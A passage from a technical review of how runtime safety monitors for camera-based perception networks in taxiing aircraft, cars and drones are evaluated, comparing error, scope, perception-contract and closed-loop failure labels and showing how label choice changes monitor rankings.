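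Lucky answers are harder to deal with. Suppose mud covers the camera lens and the network reports 0 m for every black image. Whenever the aircraft is within half a metre of the centreline, the estimate counts as correct and an alarm counts as false. Similarly, a classifier that guesses among ten equally common classes on 10,000 unreadable images will be right about 1,000 times. If a monitor sensibly flags all 10,000, about 1,000 of its alarms will count as false. No monitor could avoid these false alarms by looking at the images, because nothing in them distinguishes the lucky guesses from the wrong ones.

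Labelling every unreadable image as a positive requires a judgement about the input, which the error label was supposed to make unnecessary. Guérin and colleagues themselves ask whether a heavily brightened picture of a dog should still be labelled as a dog. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, defines the monitor's task as detecting inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". The second condition lets designers reject a black image even when the model's answer is right, though they still have to specify what they want to reject.

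The third complaint is practical. A team has to redo its error labels each time it retrains the network. If the team has stored the correct answers, relabeling takes only computing time, but getting the aircraft's true position for every frame of a video can take much more. A good network also leaves few positives to test on. With an error rate of 0.1%, a set of 10,000 images contains about ten positives, and each one the monitor misses lowers its detection rate by about ten percentage points.

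### Scope as the presence of features

Valentin and colleagues use "out-of-model-scope" for a different idea. They call an input in scope if the network's internal representation contains the task-related features its last layer relies on. If those features are missing, the system should discard the output, whether or not it is correct. This definition works well for the muddy lens, since a black image would not produce the features of a runway.

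Valentin and colleagues' network estimates where the four corners of a runway appear in an image. It divides the image into 256 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. They used an algorithm to approximate each description as a combination of at most eight patterns from a set of 512. The images came from two simulators and two satellite sources, so the same task appeared in four visual styles. They ranked the patterns by how much their frequency varied between sources, then classed the less variable half as content and the other half as style. By their measure, about 82% of the last layer's reliance was on content patterns.

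The monitor gives each selected pattern a positive weight and adds up the weights of those present in an image. It labels an image "out of scope" by default and passes it only if enough of the patterns appear.

In their test, the monitor's AUROC of 0.96 measures how well it detects a missing runway, not how well it would catch a bad estimate of a visible one. The out-of-scope images were crops that left out all four runway corners. The network always places its estimates inside the image, so it could not be right on any of them, and the error label would have marked them as positives too. The two labels differ on the crops that did show a runway. On those, the network's median error was 1.9 pixels, and much larger errors on some difficult images raised the mean to 4.4. With a tolerance of two pixels, nearly half of these crops would count as wrong, but the test treated all of them as in scope.

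The definitions would also give different results for the runway markings that caused TaxiNet's errors. If the network detects a real marking but gets the centreline's position wrong, the features are present but the output is wrong. A network might also produce the right output because of a coincidence, such as a morning shadow. That output would be acceptable under the error label, but not under the feature-based definition if the runway features were missing.

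That second verdict is attractive for an aircraft that will also fly in the afternoon, but it depends on sorting the features correctly. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that if all four image sources had clear skies, their method could class a clear-sky pattern as content. They leave it to future work to specify which features a landing network should rely on, and they present their monitor as an addition to checks on inputs and outputs.

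## The case for counting contract violations as positives

The half-metre tolerance in the earlier runway examples was arbitrary. A perception contract replaces it with limits based on how much error the controller can absorb. Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* explains the idea with a speedometer. A driver whose speedometer is never off by more than 5 mph can avoid speeding by keeping the needle 5 mph below the limit. The method works as long as the error stays within 5 mph, so a larger error should set off an alarm.

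### The two conditions of a contract

A perception contract is a map *M* that gives, for each true state *x*, the set *M*(*x*) of outputs the network may produce. The version in Miao and colleagues starts from an invariant set *R*, a set of safe states that the vehicle would never leave if its perception were perfect. Let *h*(*x*, *e*) be the network's output in state *x* and environment *e*, which covers such things as light and weather. Let *g* be the controller and *f* the function that gives the vehicle's next state. For every state in *R* and every environment that the contract covers, two conditions must hold:

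- **Conformance:** the network's output is allowed, so *h*(*x*, *e*) ∈ *M*(*x*).
- **Correctness:** any allowed output keeps the vehicle in the invariant set, so *f*(*x*, *g*(*y*)) ∈ *R* for every *y* in *M*(*x*).

If the vehicle starts in *R*, the first condition ensures that the output is allowed, and the second ensures that the next state is also in *R*. The same reasoning applies to every later step.

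A simplified runway shows what such a map looks like. Ignore the heading, and suppose that at each step the controller shifts the aircraft sideways by a tenth of the estimated distance p̂. An aircraft at p moves to p − 0.1 p̂. To keep it within 6 m of the centreline, the contract can allow only estimates in the range

10 (p − 6) ≤ p̂ ≤ 10 (p + 6)

On the centreline, the contract allows any estimate from −60 m to 60 m, because one bad step moves the aircraft by at most 6 m. At the right edge, 6 m from the centreline, it allows no negative estimate, because one would push the aircraft further right. No single tolerance in metres can express these limits. An error of 7 m is harmless on the centreline, but at the edge it violates the contract if it puts the aircraft on the wrong side of the centreline, and not if it only overstates the distance.

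### How researchers build contracts

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, built a forerunner of the contract for a lane-keeping car and a farm robot. They divided the possible states into regions and fitted a simple formula to the network's outputs in each region. The formula gave the centre of the set of allowed outputs. To set its size, they analysed the controller's code to find which outputs would violate the safety requirement, then took the largest set around the centre that excluded them.

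*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "perception contract" and a way to learn contracts as logical formulas. One program generates a formula that covers the network's outputs on a set of images. A second program checks whether the formula preserves the invariant and returns a counterexample if it does not. As in the simplified runway example, the paper's lane-keeping contracts can allow more error in the middle of the lane than at its edge.

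Engineers can prove correctness with standard tools, because it concerns only the controller and the vehicle's motion. They can test conformance but cannot prove it, because, as Astorga and colleagues explain, no formal specification defines which images correspond to which true state. Hsieh and colleagues found with 90% confidence that, in some regions, more than 90% of the network's outputs fell within the allowed set, which still leaves room for many violations. Tests also cover only the environments that someone thought to include. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) identifies the conditions under which an aircraft landing by camera is assured a safe touchdown, and others, such as a low sun, that might break the guarantee.

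The argument for using contract violations as the positive label is that the proof covers everything except the moments when the network breaks the contract, so a monitor needs to catch those moments.

Miao and colleagues offer some evidence that violations matter in practice. They simulated cruise control in 54 combinations of road, weather and controller, and the car left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead in 45 of them. They then trained a second network to map an output to the set of true states that could have produced it. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) had used a similar map from an estimate to its possible errors. Such a map works at run time because it doesn't need the true state as an input. When the controller acted on the riskiest state in the set, 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios became safe, and journeys lengthened by only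 2.8% on average.

In the other 12 runs, the logs showed that the true state was sometimes outside the learned set. On separate test data, it was inside 91.2% of the time. But Miao and colleagues describe checking the logs only for the 12 failures, so violations may have been common in the 33 safe runs too.

### An alarm no later than the first violation

Sinha and colleagues built a taxiing system around an error set that works like a contract with the same limits in every state. They consider an estimate reliable if its heading error is at most 7 degrees and its cross-track error is at most 1.3 m. They call any violation of this contract a "perception fault".

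Their controller uses model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead and carries out only the first step of each plan. At each step it computes two plans, one to continue taxiing and one to brake to a stop. The braking plan relies only on the measured speed, which does not come from the camera. This plan must keep the aircraft on the runway for every estimation error in the set and every disturbance the designers allow for. Both plans begin with the same command, so if an alarm comes at the next step, the aircraft has already started the braking plan and can continue it.

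Sinha and colleagues prove that the aircraft then stays on the runway for the whole run, provided that:

- the controller can find a valid pair of plans at the start, and the monitor raises no alarm at that first step
- every estimate before the alarm is within the error set

The estimate can be arbitrarily wrong when the alarm is raised, because the braking plan does not use it. The alarm can therefore come as late as the first violation, but no later. An alarm one frame after that may still save the aircraft, but the proof does not cover that case.

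They call the time of the first violation the *stopping time*. If a run has no violation, the stopping time is the end of the run. Each run gets one label, instead of one per frame, and is positive if it contains a violation. The monitor detects a positive run if it raises an alarm at or before the stopping time.

Scoring by run instead of by frame can reverse a comparison between monitors. Suppose there are ten runs, each with 500 violating frames after rain begins. Monitor A misses the first 50 violating frames in every run and flags the rest. Its detection rate is 90% by frame but zero by run, because at 25 images per second every alarm comes two seconds late, after the aircraft has rolled 10 m on bad estimates. Monitor B flags only the first violating frame in each run, so its detection rate is 0.2% by frame and 100% by run. If the fallback is to brake to a stop and not resume, monitor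 B is clearly better.

Counting runs also gives independent samples, because the weather is drawn afresh for each run. Consecutive frames in the same rain look much alike, so 500 of them amount to far fewer than 500 independent tests.

Labels by run don't penalise early alarms. If the first violation would have come after 90 seconds, an alarm after one second counts as a detection, although it stopped an aircraft that could have taxied safely for another 89 seconds. False alarms per hour of operation would give a fuller picture of these premature stops.

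### A bound on missed violations

Sinha and colleagues used the stopping time to set the alarm threshold. They first ran the system with the simulator's true position in place of the monitor, so that the aircraft braked at the first violation. They kept the monitor score at that moment from each run with a violation, which gave a set of scores *A*. They then applied conformal prediction, a statistical method that ranks a new score among past ones.

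Suppose 49 calibration runs had a violation and the designers accept a miss rate δ of 10%. With no tied scores, the method sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score. If the next run with a violation comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 50 gaps between and around the old scores. Five of those gaps are below the threshold, so the new score falls below it 10% of the time.

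The general guarantee is slightly looser. For a run that contains a violation, the probability that the monitor raises no alarm by the stopping time is at most

δ + 1 / (|A| + 1) + TV

The first term is the miss rate the designers chose. The second is a penalty for limited data, which depends on |A|, the number of calibration runs that had a violation. The penalty is 2 percentage points with 49 such runs and 20 with four. Recording more runs without a violation does not reduce it.

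TV stands for total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Here it compares the distribution of first violations in calibration with that in operation. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap, in which case the bound is useless. It could be close to 1 for a system calibrated in rain and then used in snow. Sinha and colleagues show that the term disappears if the mix of environments stays the same and the designers collect the calibration runs as described above.

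The guarantee holds for any monitor score, even a random number. With δ at 10%, a monitor that scored images at random would satisfy it by raising an alarm on about nine images in ten. Meeting the bound is therefore no evidence that the score is good, so the score has to be judged by its false-alarm rate. The designers also need at least 20 calibration runs with a violation to guarantee a total miss rate of 5%. With fewer, the monitor will raise an alarm on everything.

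Sinha and colleagues used 100 calibration runs and 900 test runs. All began in clear weather, and the type, severity and starting time of any bad weather varied at random. The share of missed violations stayed within the bound at every setting they tried. The monitor almost never stopped a run that had no violation, even when they limited the total miss rate to 5%. With a limit of 10%, no aircraft left the runway.

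These are strong results for a threshold based on 100 runs, when the perception network needed 40,000 training images. But the test suited the monitor, which scored images by an autoencoder's reconstruction error. That error measures novelty, and the violations came mainly from weather missing from the training images. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the monitor detects violations on familiar images, such as those caused by runway markings in TaxiNet.

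### Right class, wrong distance

Some studies of the taxiing network sort its outputs into classes instead of choosing a tolerance. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this to calculate the probability that an aircraft using Boeing's network would leave the taxiway. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) gives the class boundaries. The central position class runs from −1.6 m to 1.6 m, the next class on each side extends to 4.8 m, and the outermost classes extend to 8 m. The central heading class covers a little under 12 degrees either way.

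An evaluator could then call an output wrong if it falls in the wrong class. Some of the resulting labels are odd compared with the error set of Sinha and colleagues.

| True value | Estimate | Error | Class label | Contract label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.7 m | 0.2 m | Wrong | Within bound |
| −1.5 m | 1.5 m | 3.0 m | Right | Violation |
| −11° | 11° | 22° | Right | Violation |

The steering rule φ = −0.74 p − 0.44 θ shows which verdicts make more sense. With the heading at zero, the first estimate changes the steering angle only slightly, from −1.11 to −1.26. The second changes it from 1.11 to −1.11, so the aircraft turns away from the centreline.

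A label should match the controller that will act on the output. The classes make sense in the model that Păsăreanu and colleagues analysed because they also simplified the controller to receive only the class. Two estimates in the same class then lead to the same command, but even a tiny error can change the command if it crosses the edge of the central class.

Accuracy by class cannot replace a count of violations either. When the aircraft was in the central band, Boeing's network predicted the correct class for 3,440 of 4,084 images, or 84%. Any of those 3,440 estimates could have been off by up to 3.2 m. Most of the incorrect estimates fell in the neighbouring class on the right, and some may have been off by only centimetres.

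### Who sets the bound

Sinha and colleagues describe the error set as a hyperparameter, a setting that the designer chooses. A larger set means fewer alarms, so the fallback is triggered less often, but it requires more cautious driving because there is less room to manoeuvre. In their task, the aircraft must stay within 6 m of the centreline. With an error bound of 1.3 m, the estimated position can be at most 4.7 m from the line, because the true position might be 1.3 m further out. With a bound of 2 m, the limit would be 4 m.

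The right error bound for the label therefore depends on the controller. If an evaluator tightens the label to 1 m without changing the controller, the proof still holds, but some positives are errors that the controller was designed to tolerate. Loosening it to 2 m is worse, because the monitor can then get a perfect score while missing errors that the proof does not cover.

Published tolerances for taxiing differ. Păsăreanu and colleagues looked inside Boeing's network for signs of misbehaviour, which they defined as any error above 1.0 m or 5 degrees. The network's average error on their 11,108 images was 1.185 m and 7.86 degrees, so the typical cross-track error lies between the two published limits. If the cross-track errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero with that average size, about 50% of the images would be positives at a limit of 1.0 m, 38% at 1.3 m and 28% at 1.6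 m, so moving the limit by 30 cm would change the label of roughly one image in ten.

Labels by run can be even more sensitive to the bound, because a single frame over it makes the whole run positive. If violations occur independently in runs of 1,000 frames, and one frame in 10,000 exceeds the bound, about 10% of runs are positive. If a slightly tighter bound raises that rate to one frame in 1,000, 63% are positive. Real violations tend to come in bursts, which reduces the effect, but it is still useful for evaluators to report how their results change with the bound.

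### Errors close to the bound

A simulator provides the aircraft's exact position, but on a real runway the evaluator has to measure it with an instrument that has its own errors. If the instrument is accurate to within 10 cm and the bound is 1.3 m, the label is uncertain whenever the measured error is between 1.2 m and 1.4 m. Under the normal distribution assumed above, this affects about 7% of images.

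An aircraft rolling at 5 m/s with its nose 7 degrees off the centreline drifts sideways at about 0.6 m/s. If the camera and instrument clocks differ by a tenth of a second, the measured position is off by another 6 cm.

Measurement uncertainty matters most for the stopping time. If the estimation error grows by 10 cm per second as light rain thickens, a measurement uncertainty of 10 cm makes the time of the first violation uncertain by one second, or 25 frames, either way. The evaluator then cannot tell whether an alarm half a second after the apparent violation was late. A cautious evaluator can lower the labelling limit to 1.2 m, which ensures that every real violation counts as a positive but also includes some errors within the bound. Another option is to leave out the doubtful cases and report how many there were.

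### Margins that widen at run time

A fixed bound forces the controller to allow for the same error in clear weather and in fog. In *ATOM-CBF*, Yun and Azizan (2025) replaced it with a margin that grows with the network's uncertainty about each input. They measure uncertainty by the disagreement among several networks or by a method that needs only one network and less computation.

To calibrate the margin, they take familiar inputs with known true states and divide each error by the uncertainty score for that input. They discard inputs whose uncertainty is far from the average, because a score close to zero would make the ratio very large. They keep the largest remaining ratio for each quantity the network estimates. At run time, they multiply these ratios by the current uncertainty score and combine the results into one margin. If the largest ratio for distance were 4 m per unit of uncertainty,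 a score of 0.2 would give a margin of 0.8 m. A safety filter then changes the controller's command only as much as needed to leave room for an error of that size.

In simulation, this kept a small racing car with a laser scanner and a four-legged robot with a camera safe on unfamiliar inputs. Yun and Azizan call the assurance empirical. The calibration uses only familiar data, and nothing guarantees that the ratio of error to uncertainty stays the same on unfamiliar inputs. The method also fails when a network is wrong but its uncertainty is low. On the stretches of runway where Gupta and colleagues found five TaxiNets agreeing on a wrong estimate, a margin based on their disagreement would stay narrow.

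An adaptive margin also complicates scoring, because the uncertainty score under test affects which errors count as positives. An error of 1.5 m is a violation when the margin is 0.8 m but not when it is 2 m. A method could avoid violations by always reporting high uncertainty, but the vehicle would hardly move. An evaluator comparing such methods therefore needs to report the width of the margins along with the number of violations.

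### Violations that do no harm

After a violation, the proof no longer applies, but the aircraft will not necessarily crash. In the test by Sinha and colleagues with a 10% limit on misses, over 80% of the aircraft that the monitor stopped would otherwise have left the runway. The rest would have stayed on it. Sinha and colleagues attribute these unnecessary stops to their imperfect monitor score. But the monitor rarely stopped runs without a violation, so many of these stops were probably correct under the contract label. A better score would not remove them, because under that label every violation should raise an alarm.

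More surprisingly, Hsieh and colleagues found that their network's outputs often fell outside the allowed set when the vehicle was very safe, in the middle of the lane and pointing straight ahead. A contract can become strict there if it requires progress as well as safety. Li, Ji and colleagues developed contracts of this kind for automated landing, which require the aircraft to converge on its intended path. In the simplified runway example, suppose the contract requires the aircraft never to move further from the centreline. When the aircraft is 0.1 m to the right, the contract allows only estimates from 0 to 2 m. An estimate of −0.1 m is a violation, although it would move the aircraft only 1 cm further away.

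A contract also doesn't show how dangerous a violation is. Watson and colleagues criticize contracts in general for this, and instead estimate the probability of an accident from how often the network makes each kind of error. Labels from reachability analysis address the same weakness because they are based on whether the aircraft would leave the runway.

Astorga and colleagues see the extra strictness as an advantage. A car that misjudges its position on a dry road may still stay in its lane, and a test based only on the outcome will count that as a success. The contract has to hold at other speeds and on wet roads too, so the same misjudgement can count as a violation. If an evaluator can do only a few hundred runs in good conditions, the violation may be the only warning of what would happen in bad ones.

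## The case for counting closed-loop failures as positives

Researchers who label by closed-loop failure count an error as a positive only if it leads the vehicle into an unsafe state. A misjudgement that leaves the car in its lane is a negative, because it does no harm on that run. The label therefore depends on everything that turns an image into motion, including the controller, the speed and the surroundings. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, note that the same error by a fast drone is far more dangerous near a wall than in an empty hallway. Ferreira and colleagues contrast missing a pedestrian who is crossing the road with mistaking a tree for a street lamp, which may not change the car's behaviour. They also cite Haq and colleagues, who found safety violations in simulation that offline tests could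 not identify.

### Labelling images with a reachable tube

The direct way to label an image is to place a simulated aircraft where the image was taken, let the network steer, and see whether the aircraft leaves the runway. Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that doing this from a million starting states would take about 70 days. They instead compute a *backward reachable tube*, the set of all starting states from which the aircraft, steered by the network, leaves the runway within a fixed time. They set this time to 10 seconds, during which the aircraft rolls 50 m.

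Each state gets a value *V*, the smallest margin to the runway edge that the aircraft will have in that time. At Grant County, where the edge is 10 m from the centreline, the margin at any moment is 10 − |p|. In short time steps, the calculation looks like this:

V(x, k + 1) = min{ 10 − |p|, V(x′, k) }

Here p is the aircraft's true distance from the centreline in state x, x′ is the next state, and k is the number of steps ahead. When k = 0, V is the current margin. A state is in the tube if V is zero or less. Suppose the aircraft starts 4 m to the right of the centreline and a marking causes it to drift to 10.3 m. Then V is −0.3, so the starting state is in the tube. If the aircraft drifts only to 9.8 m and comes back, V is 0.2 and the starting state is outside the tube.

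This method is faster because each state needs only one image. The simulator renders the image, the network estimates the position, and the steering rule gives the command that determines x′. The value of x′ already accounts for the rest of the run. Chakraborty and colleagues solve a continuous-time version of the equation by training a second neural network to approximate V. This second network also takes the time of day and the cloud cover as inputs. The whole computation took about 15 hours.

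A program can then label images automatically. It picks a state and conditions at random, renders the image, and labels it positive if the state is in the tube. This avoids the need for an error tolerance, but someone must still choose how far ahead to look. An aircraft that would leave the runway after 11 seconds counts as safe because the failure falls outside that window.

The tube can also help explain failures, such as those runway markings caused in TaxiNet. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered one such marking with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft stayed on the runway. It also stayed on the runway at night, when the marking was too dark to mislead the network. A random search needed 145 simulations on average to find one failure of this kind.

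### A detector trained on the labels

Chakraborty and colleagues used these labels to train a monitor, an image classifier that estimates the probability that an image leads to failure. They trained it on 240,000 morning and night images from three runways. They then tested it on 120,000 evening images from five runways, including two, at Newark and San Francisco, that were not in the training data.

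They set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, as Sinha and colleagues did, but calibrated it on single images instead of whole runs. For a target detection rate of 99.5%, the monitor had to raise an alarm whenever the estimated probability of failure reached 1.9%. The table gives averages over the five runways.

| Threshold | Detection rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm at a probability of 50% | 98.0% | 94.3% |
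| Calibrated on familiar conditions | 99.2% | 89.8% |
| Recalibrated with images from the test conditions | 99.5% | 87.3% |

These are high detection rates for an unfamiliar time of day, but the false alarms were unevenly spread. At San Francisco in clear weather, the threshold calibrated on familiar conditions gave a detection rate of 99.9% but an accuracy of only 72%. The monitor missed almost no positives there, so nearly all its mistakes were false alarms, which occurred on about 28% of all images. With false alarms that frequent, an aircraft that braked to a stop at the first alarm would travel only a very short distance.

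Most of the monitor's mistakes were on states near the boundary of the tube. Two almost identical images can have opposite labels there if one aircraft barely leaves the runway and the other barely stays on it. The monitor also did poorly on yellow lines that confused TaxiNet, because no training runway had them.

Chakraborty and colleagues then connected the monitor to the fallback, which slows the aircraft slightly at each alarm. The tube shrank from 25.75% of the state space to 14.83%, a 42% reduction. More than half of the failing states still led to failure, although the monitor had flagged nearly all positives in the image tests. Some of those states are so close to the edge that the aircraft cannot turn back in time. In others the braking may have been too gentle, since the aircraft takes 50 m to stop even under continuous alarms. So even with closed-loop labels, the detection rate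 does not measure the share of accidents prevented.

### Large errors that recover and small errors that do not

Chakraborty and colleagues also labelled states by the size of TaxiNet's error, to find out whether the tube was worth computing. With a threshold of 0.45 on their error scale, the two sets of labels disagreed in both directions. The aircraft recovered from one state with a large error but left the runway from another with a small one. The mismatch remained at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.6.

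No threshold labels both states correctly. A threshold low enough to mark the failing state as a positive, despite its small error, also marks the state that recovered, because that state's error was larger.

Chakraborty and colleagues report that a detector trained on the error labels made the same mistakes. They compared the labels on maps of the state space without counting the disagreements, so this shows that the labels differ but not how often. They also tried uncertainty scores. The ensemble of TaxiNets disagreed about some safe states near the centre. SCOD, which measures how unusual an input is relative to what the network learned in training, matched the tube better but still missed failures on the left half of the runway.

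The small error that led to failure does not refute a valid perception contract. If the aircraft leaves the runway and the contract's proof models its motion accurately, then either the aircraft started outside the invariant set or some estimate violated the contract.

No proof showed that keeping errors below 0.45 would keep the aircraft on the runway. If every error on a run stayed below 0.45 and the aircraft still left the runway, then 0.45 was not a contract for that controller and starting state. If a later error exceeded 0.45, the run contained a violation, and the error label marked a later image than the tube did. The 1.3 m limit of Sinha and colleagues would not guarantee safety here either, because their proof covers their own controller, not TaxiNet's simple steering rule.

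So for runs that start in the invariant set, contract labels catch every failure that closed-loop labels catch. The advantage of closed-loop labels is that alarms on harmless errors don't count as correct.

### Counting accidents instead of frames

Harmless errors can greatly affect a monitor's results. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022), Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues simulated a car on a city street where a pedestrian suddenly steps out from between parked cars. The car brakes if its object detector finds a pedestrian in a zone ahead. A monitor checks the contrast of each image and whether the detected boxes are consistent from frame to frame, and stops the car if either check fails. They ran the scene 53 times with different image faults, such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels.

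They first scored each frame by whether the detector had missed an object or reported one that wasn't there. They then scored the same monitor by whether the car hit the pedestrian and how long the car kept moving.

| Scoring | Hazard removed | Hazard remaining | Availability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| By frame | 18.7% | 6.0% | 6.5% |
| By accident | 7.5% | 7.5% | 80% |

In frame-by-frame scoring, the monitor caught about three-quarters of the errors and raised few false alarms. But it prevented only half of the collisions, and it cut the car's running time by 80%.

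The cost rose so much because any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, so one early alarm was enough to lose most of it. A run lasted 220 frames, and the frame scores correspond to an average of about 14 false alarms and 41 correct ones per run. Many of the correct alarms probably prevented no accident, since about 85% of the runs would have ended without one anyway. The frame score counts those alarms as correct even though they lose driving time, which the accident score includes.

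The exact figures depend on a harsh fallback and a small sample. A car that could resume driving after a false alarm would lose much less time. An accident rate of 15% over 53 runs is about eight accidents, so "half" means about four.

Guerin and colleagues also tested a monitor for drones making an emergency landing in a city. A network labels each pixel of an aerial image with a class such as road, building or tree, and the system proposes circular landing zones that appear free of roads and buildings. The monitor examines each zone again at higher resolution and rejects it if it finds a forbidden pixel. If no zone is left, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is.

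The evaluation used 420 images, most of them with added faults such as fog or motion blur. The monitor appeared to remove about 80% of the hazard when each proposed zone was scored separately, but only about a third when the comparison was between where the drone would land with and without the monitor. The zone score ignored false alarms, even though rejecting a safe zone can leave the drone with no better option than a parachute descent onto a road. On some images, the monitor made the landing more dangerous.

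The drone example is a strong argument for looking at the whole system, because a false alarm there can itself cause an accident. Labels that mark only perception errors can't account for that. In the taxiing examples, a false alarm causes a delay, which an evaluator can weigh separately from safety.

### Recent tests with the monitor in the loop

Several recent driving studies have also judged monitors or perception errors by their consequences. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, built a monitor for networks that plan a path directly from camera images. On recorded drives, they labelled a plan positive if it would bring the car within 1 m of another road user. They then tested the monitor in a simulator that generates realistic camera images, and made the car brake to a standstill when the predicted risk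 was high. In scenarios designed to be dangerous, the collision rate of a planner called UniAD fell from 63.9% to 23.7%.

A simpler version of the monitor reduced it to 26.5%. The two versions were much further apart on the recorded drives, with AUROCs of 90% and 82%. The driving scenes differed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a clear lead on labelled data may make only a small difference to the number of crashes. Dangerous scenarios also make an overly cautious monitor look good, because a car that braked all the time would probably avoid many of the same collisions, so false alarms have to be measured in ordinary traffic as well.

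*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) avoids the work of closed-loop simulation by weighting each error directly. It weights a phantom object by how much speed the car would lose by slowing for it, and a missed object by how hard the car would have to brake once it detected the object. Briefly missing a parked car 15 m ahead therefore gets a much larger weight than briefly missing one 100 m ahead. The weights don't show whether the car would have crashed, because in a real drive it keeps planning and may make up for the error.

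### Positives without a perception error

Some closed-loop failures happen even when perception is perfect. Chakraborty and Bansal computed a second tube for an aircraft whose network always gives the exact position, and it was smaller than the first but not empty. For example, an aircraft half a metre from the right edge and pointing 28 degrees outward drifts sideways at more than 2 m/s and crosses the edge in about a fifth of a second, even with a perfect estimate. The closed-loop label still marks the image taken at that starting position as a positive.

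A monitor can therefore score well by recognising dangerous positions instead of bad estimates. The detector of Chakraborty and colleagues learned to flag images in which the runway's edge was close. That is useful for preventing accidents, but it is weak evidence that the monitor can detect the network's errors.

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, found a similar problem with a driving planner. They tried to predict when its planned path would be more than 2 m, on average, from the path the car took. A monitor that used the planner's internal features had an AUROC of 0.868. One that used only the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924, and adding the internal features did not clearly improve it. The second monitor had an advantage because the planned path is part of the definition of this error. But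 the internal features also brought no clear improvement for other kinds of failure, including coming too close to other road users and touching the road boundary.

Evaluators could run the same check on a taxiing monitor by comparing it with a simple baseline that uses only the aircraft's position and heading. They could also subtract the perfect-perception tube from the actual one, so that only states that fail because of the network count as positives.

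That would still leave some images labelled positive because of a later failure. The network's estimate may be accurate when the aircraft is 40 m from a misleading marking, but if the marking will cause the aircraft to leave the runway within 10 seconds, the image is already a positive. An early warning would be valuable, but the marking may be too small in the image for any monitor to recognise, in which case a miss is weak evidence of a poor monitor.

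### A label for one complete system

The strongest objection to closed-loop labels is that they apply only to the system that produced them. In their cruise-control experiments, Miao and colleagues tested three steering controllers with the same perception networks, on the same three roads and in the same five kinds of bad weather. Without their correction method, every controller was unsafe in all 15 combinations of road and weather. With it, one controller was safe in 6 of the 15, another in 12 and the third in all 15. Labels taken from the first controller's runs would be wrong for many of the third controller's runs.

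Speed also matters, because a faster aircraft travels further on each bad estimate. The surroundings matter too. Gupta and colleagues note that the images that lead an indoor robot to fail can change from one room to the next.

If an evaluator computes the tube with the monitor and fallback switched on, every accident these prevent counts as a negative, and the alarms that prevented it count as false positives. In the taxiing system, this would remove 42% of the failing states from the positives. The labels should therefore come from the system without its monitor, and a separate test should measure how much the monitor and fallback help.

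Closed-loop labels also depend on a realistic simulator, which Chakraborty and colleagues call a key assumption of their method. Evaluators can measure estimation errors on a real runway while a pilot steers safely, but they could observe a closed-loop failure there only by letting the aircraft roll off the edge. Simulated images can differ from real ones, and a small difference in how a marking looks might change whether the network follows it.

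Reachability analysis also needs a simple model of how the vehicle moves. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) avoids the need for one by using a sequence of images to directly predict the probability that a vehicle will stay safe. A probability also suits states near the boundary of the tube better than a yes-or-no label. The prediction is still specific to a particular vehicle and controller.

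With a contract, engineers who retrain the network only have to repeat the error measurements, because the proof about the controller still holds. If they use closed-loop labels, they have to recompute the tube and relabel every image whenever they change the network or the controller. For the aircraft, that takes about 15 hours. For an indoor robot with a five-dimensional state, Chakraborty and Bansal needed six and a half days, and the result covered only one section of the robot's state space.

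## How the choice of label changes which monitor looks best

Novelty labels are quick to produce, while closed-loop labels can take days. But scoring monitors against novelty labels may rank them in the wrong order, as a simple example shows. Suppose there are 10,000 runway frames, 1,000 of them novel and 9,000 familiar. The network violates its perception contract on 300 of the novel frames and 100 of the familiar ones, and its other estimates are harmless. Two monitors raise the following alarms.

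| Frames | Number | Monitor A flags | Monitor B flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel, violation | 300 | 270 | 280 |
| Novel, harmless | 700 | 630 | 20 |
| Familiar, violation | 100 | 1 | 60 |
| Familiar, harmless | 8,900 | 89 | 76 |

The two labels turn these counts into very different scores.

| Label | A: detection rate | A: false-alarm rate | B: detection rate | B: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
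| Novel input | 90% | 1.0% | 30% | 1.5% |
| Contract violation | 68% | 7.5% | 85% | 1.0% |

Monitor A scores better on both measures under the novelty label, but monitor B does under the violation label, even though each monitor's alarms are the same under both labels. Monitor A would let 129 violations reach the controller, compared with 60 for monitor B. It would also raise 719 alarms on harmless frames, compared with 96 for monitor B.

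### Why the order reverses

Monitor A detects novelty well but nothing else. It flags 90% of the novel frames, whether or not the estimate is harmless, and 1% of the familiar ones. Monitor B flags 93% of the violations on novel frames and almost none of the harmless novel frames. The novelty label counts those unflagged harmless frames as misses, so B's detection rate under that label is only 30%.

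Let *v* be the share of all violations that occur on novel frames. Let *d*ₙ be the share of violations on novel frames that the monitor flags, and *d*_f the share on familiar frames. The detection rate for violations is a weighted average of the two:

D = v dₙ + (1 − v) d_f

Here v is 300 out of 400, or 75%. Monitor A gets 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.68, and monitor B gets 0.75 × 0.93 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.85. The false-alarm rate is also a weighted average. Novel frames make up 7.3% of the harmless frames (700 of 9,600), and false alarms on these frames account for most of monitor A's 7.5% false-alarm rate.

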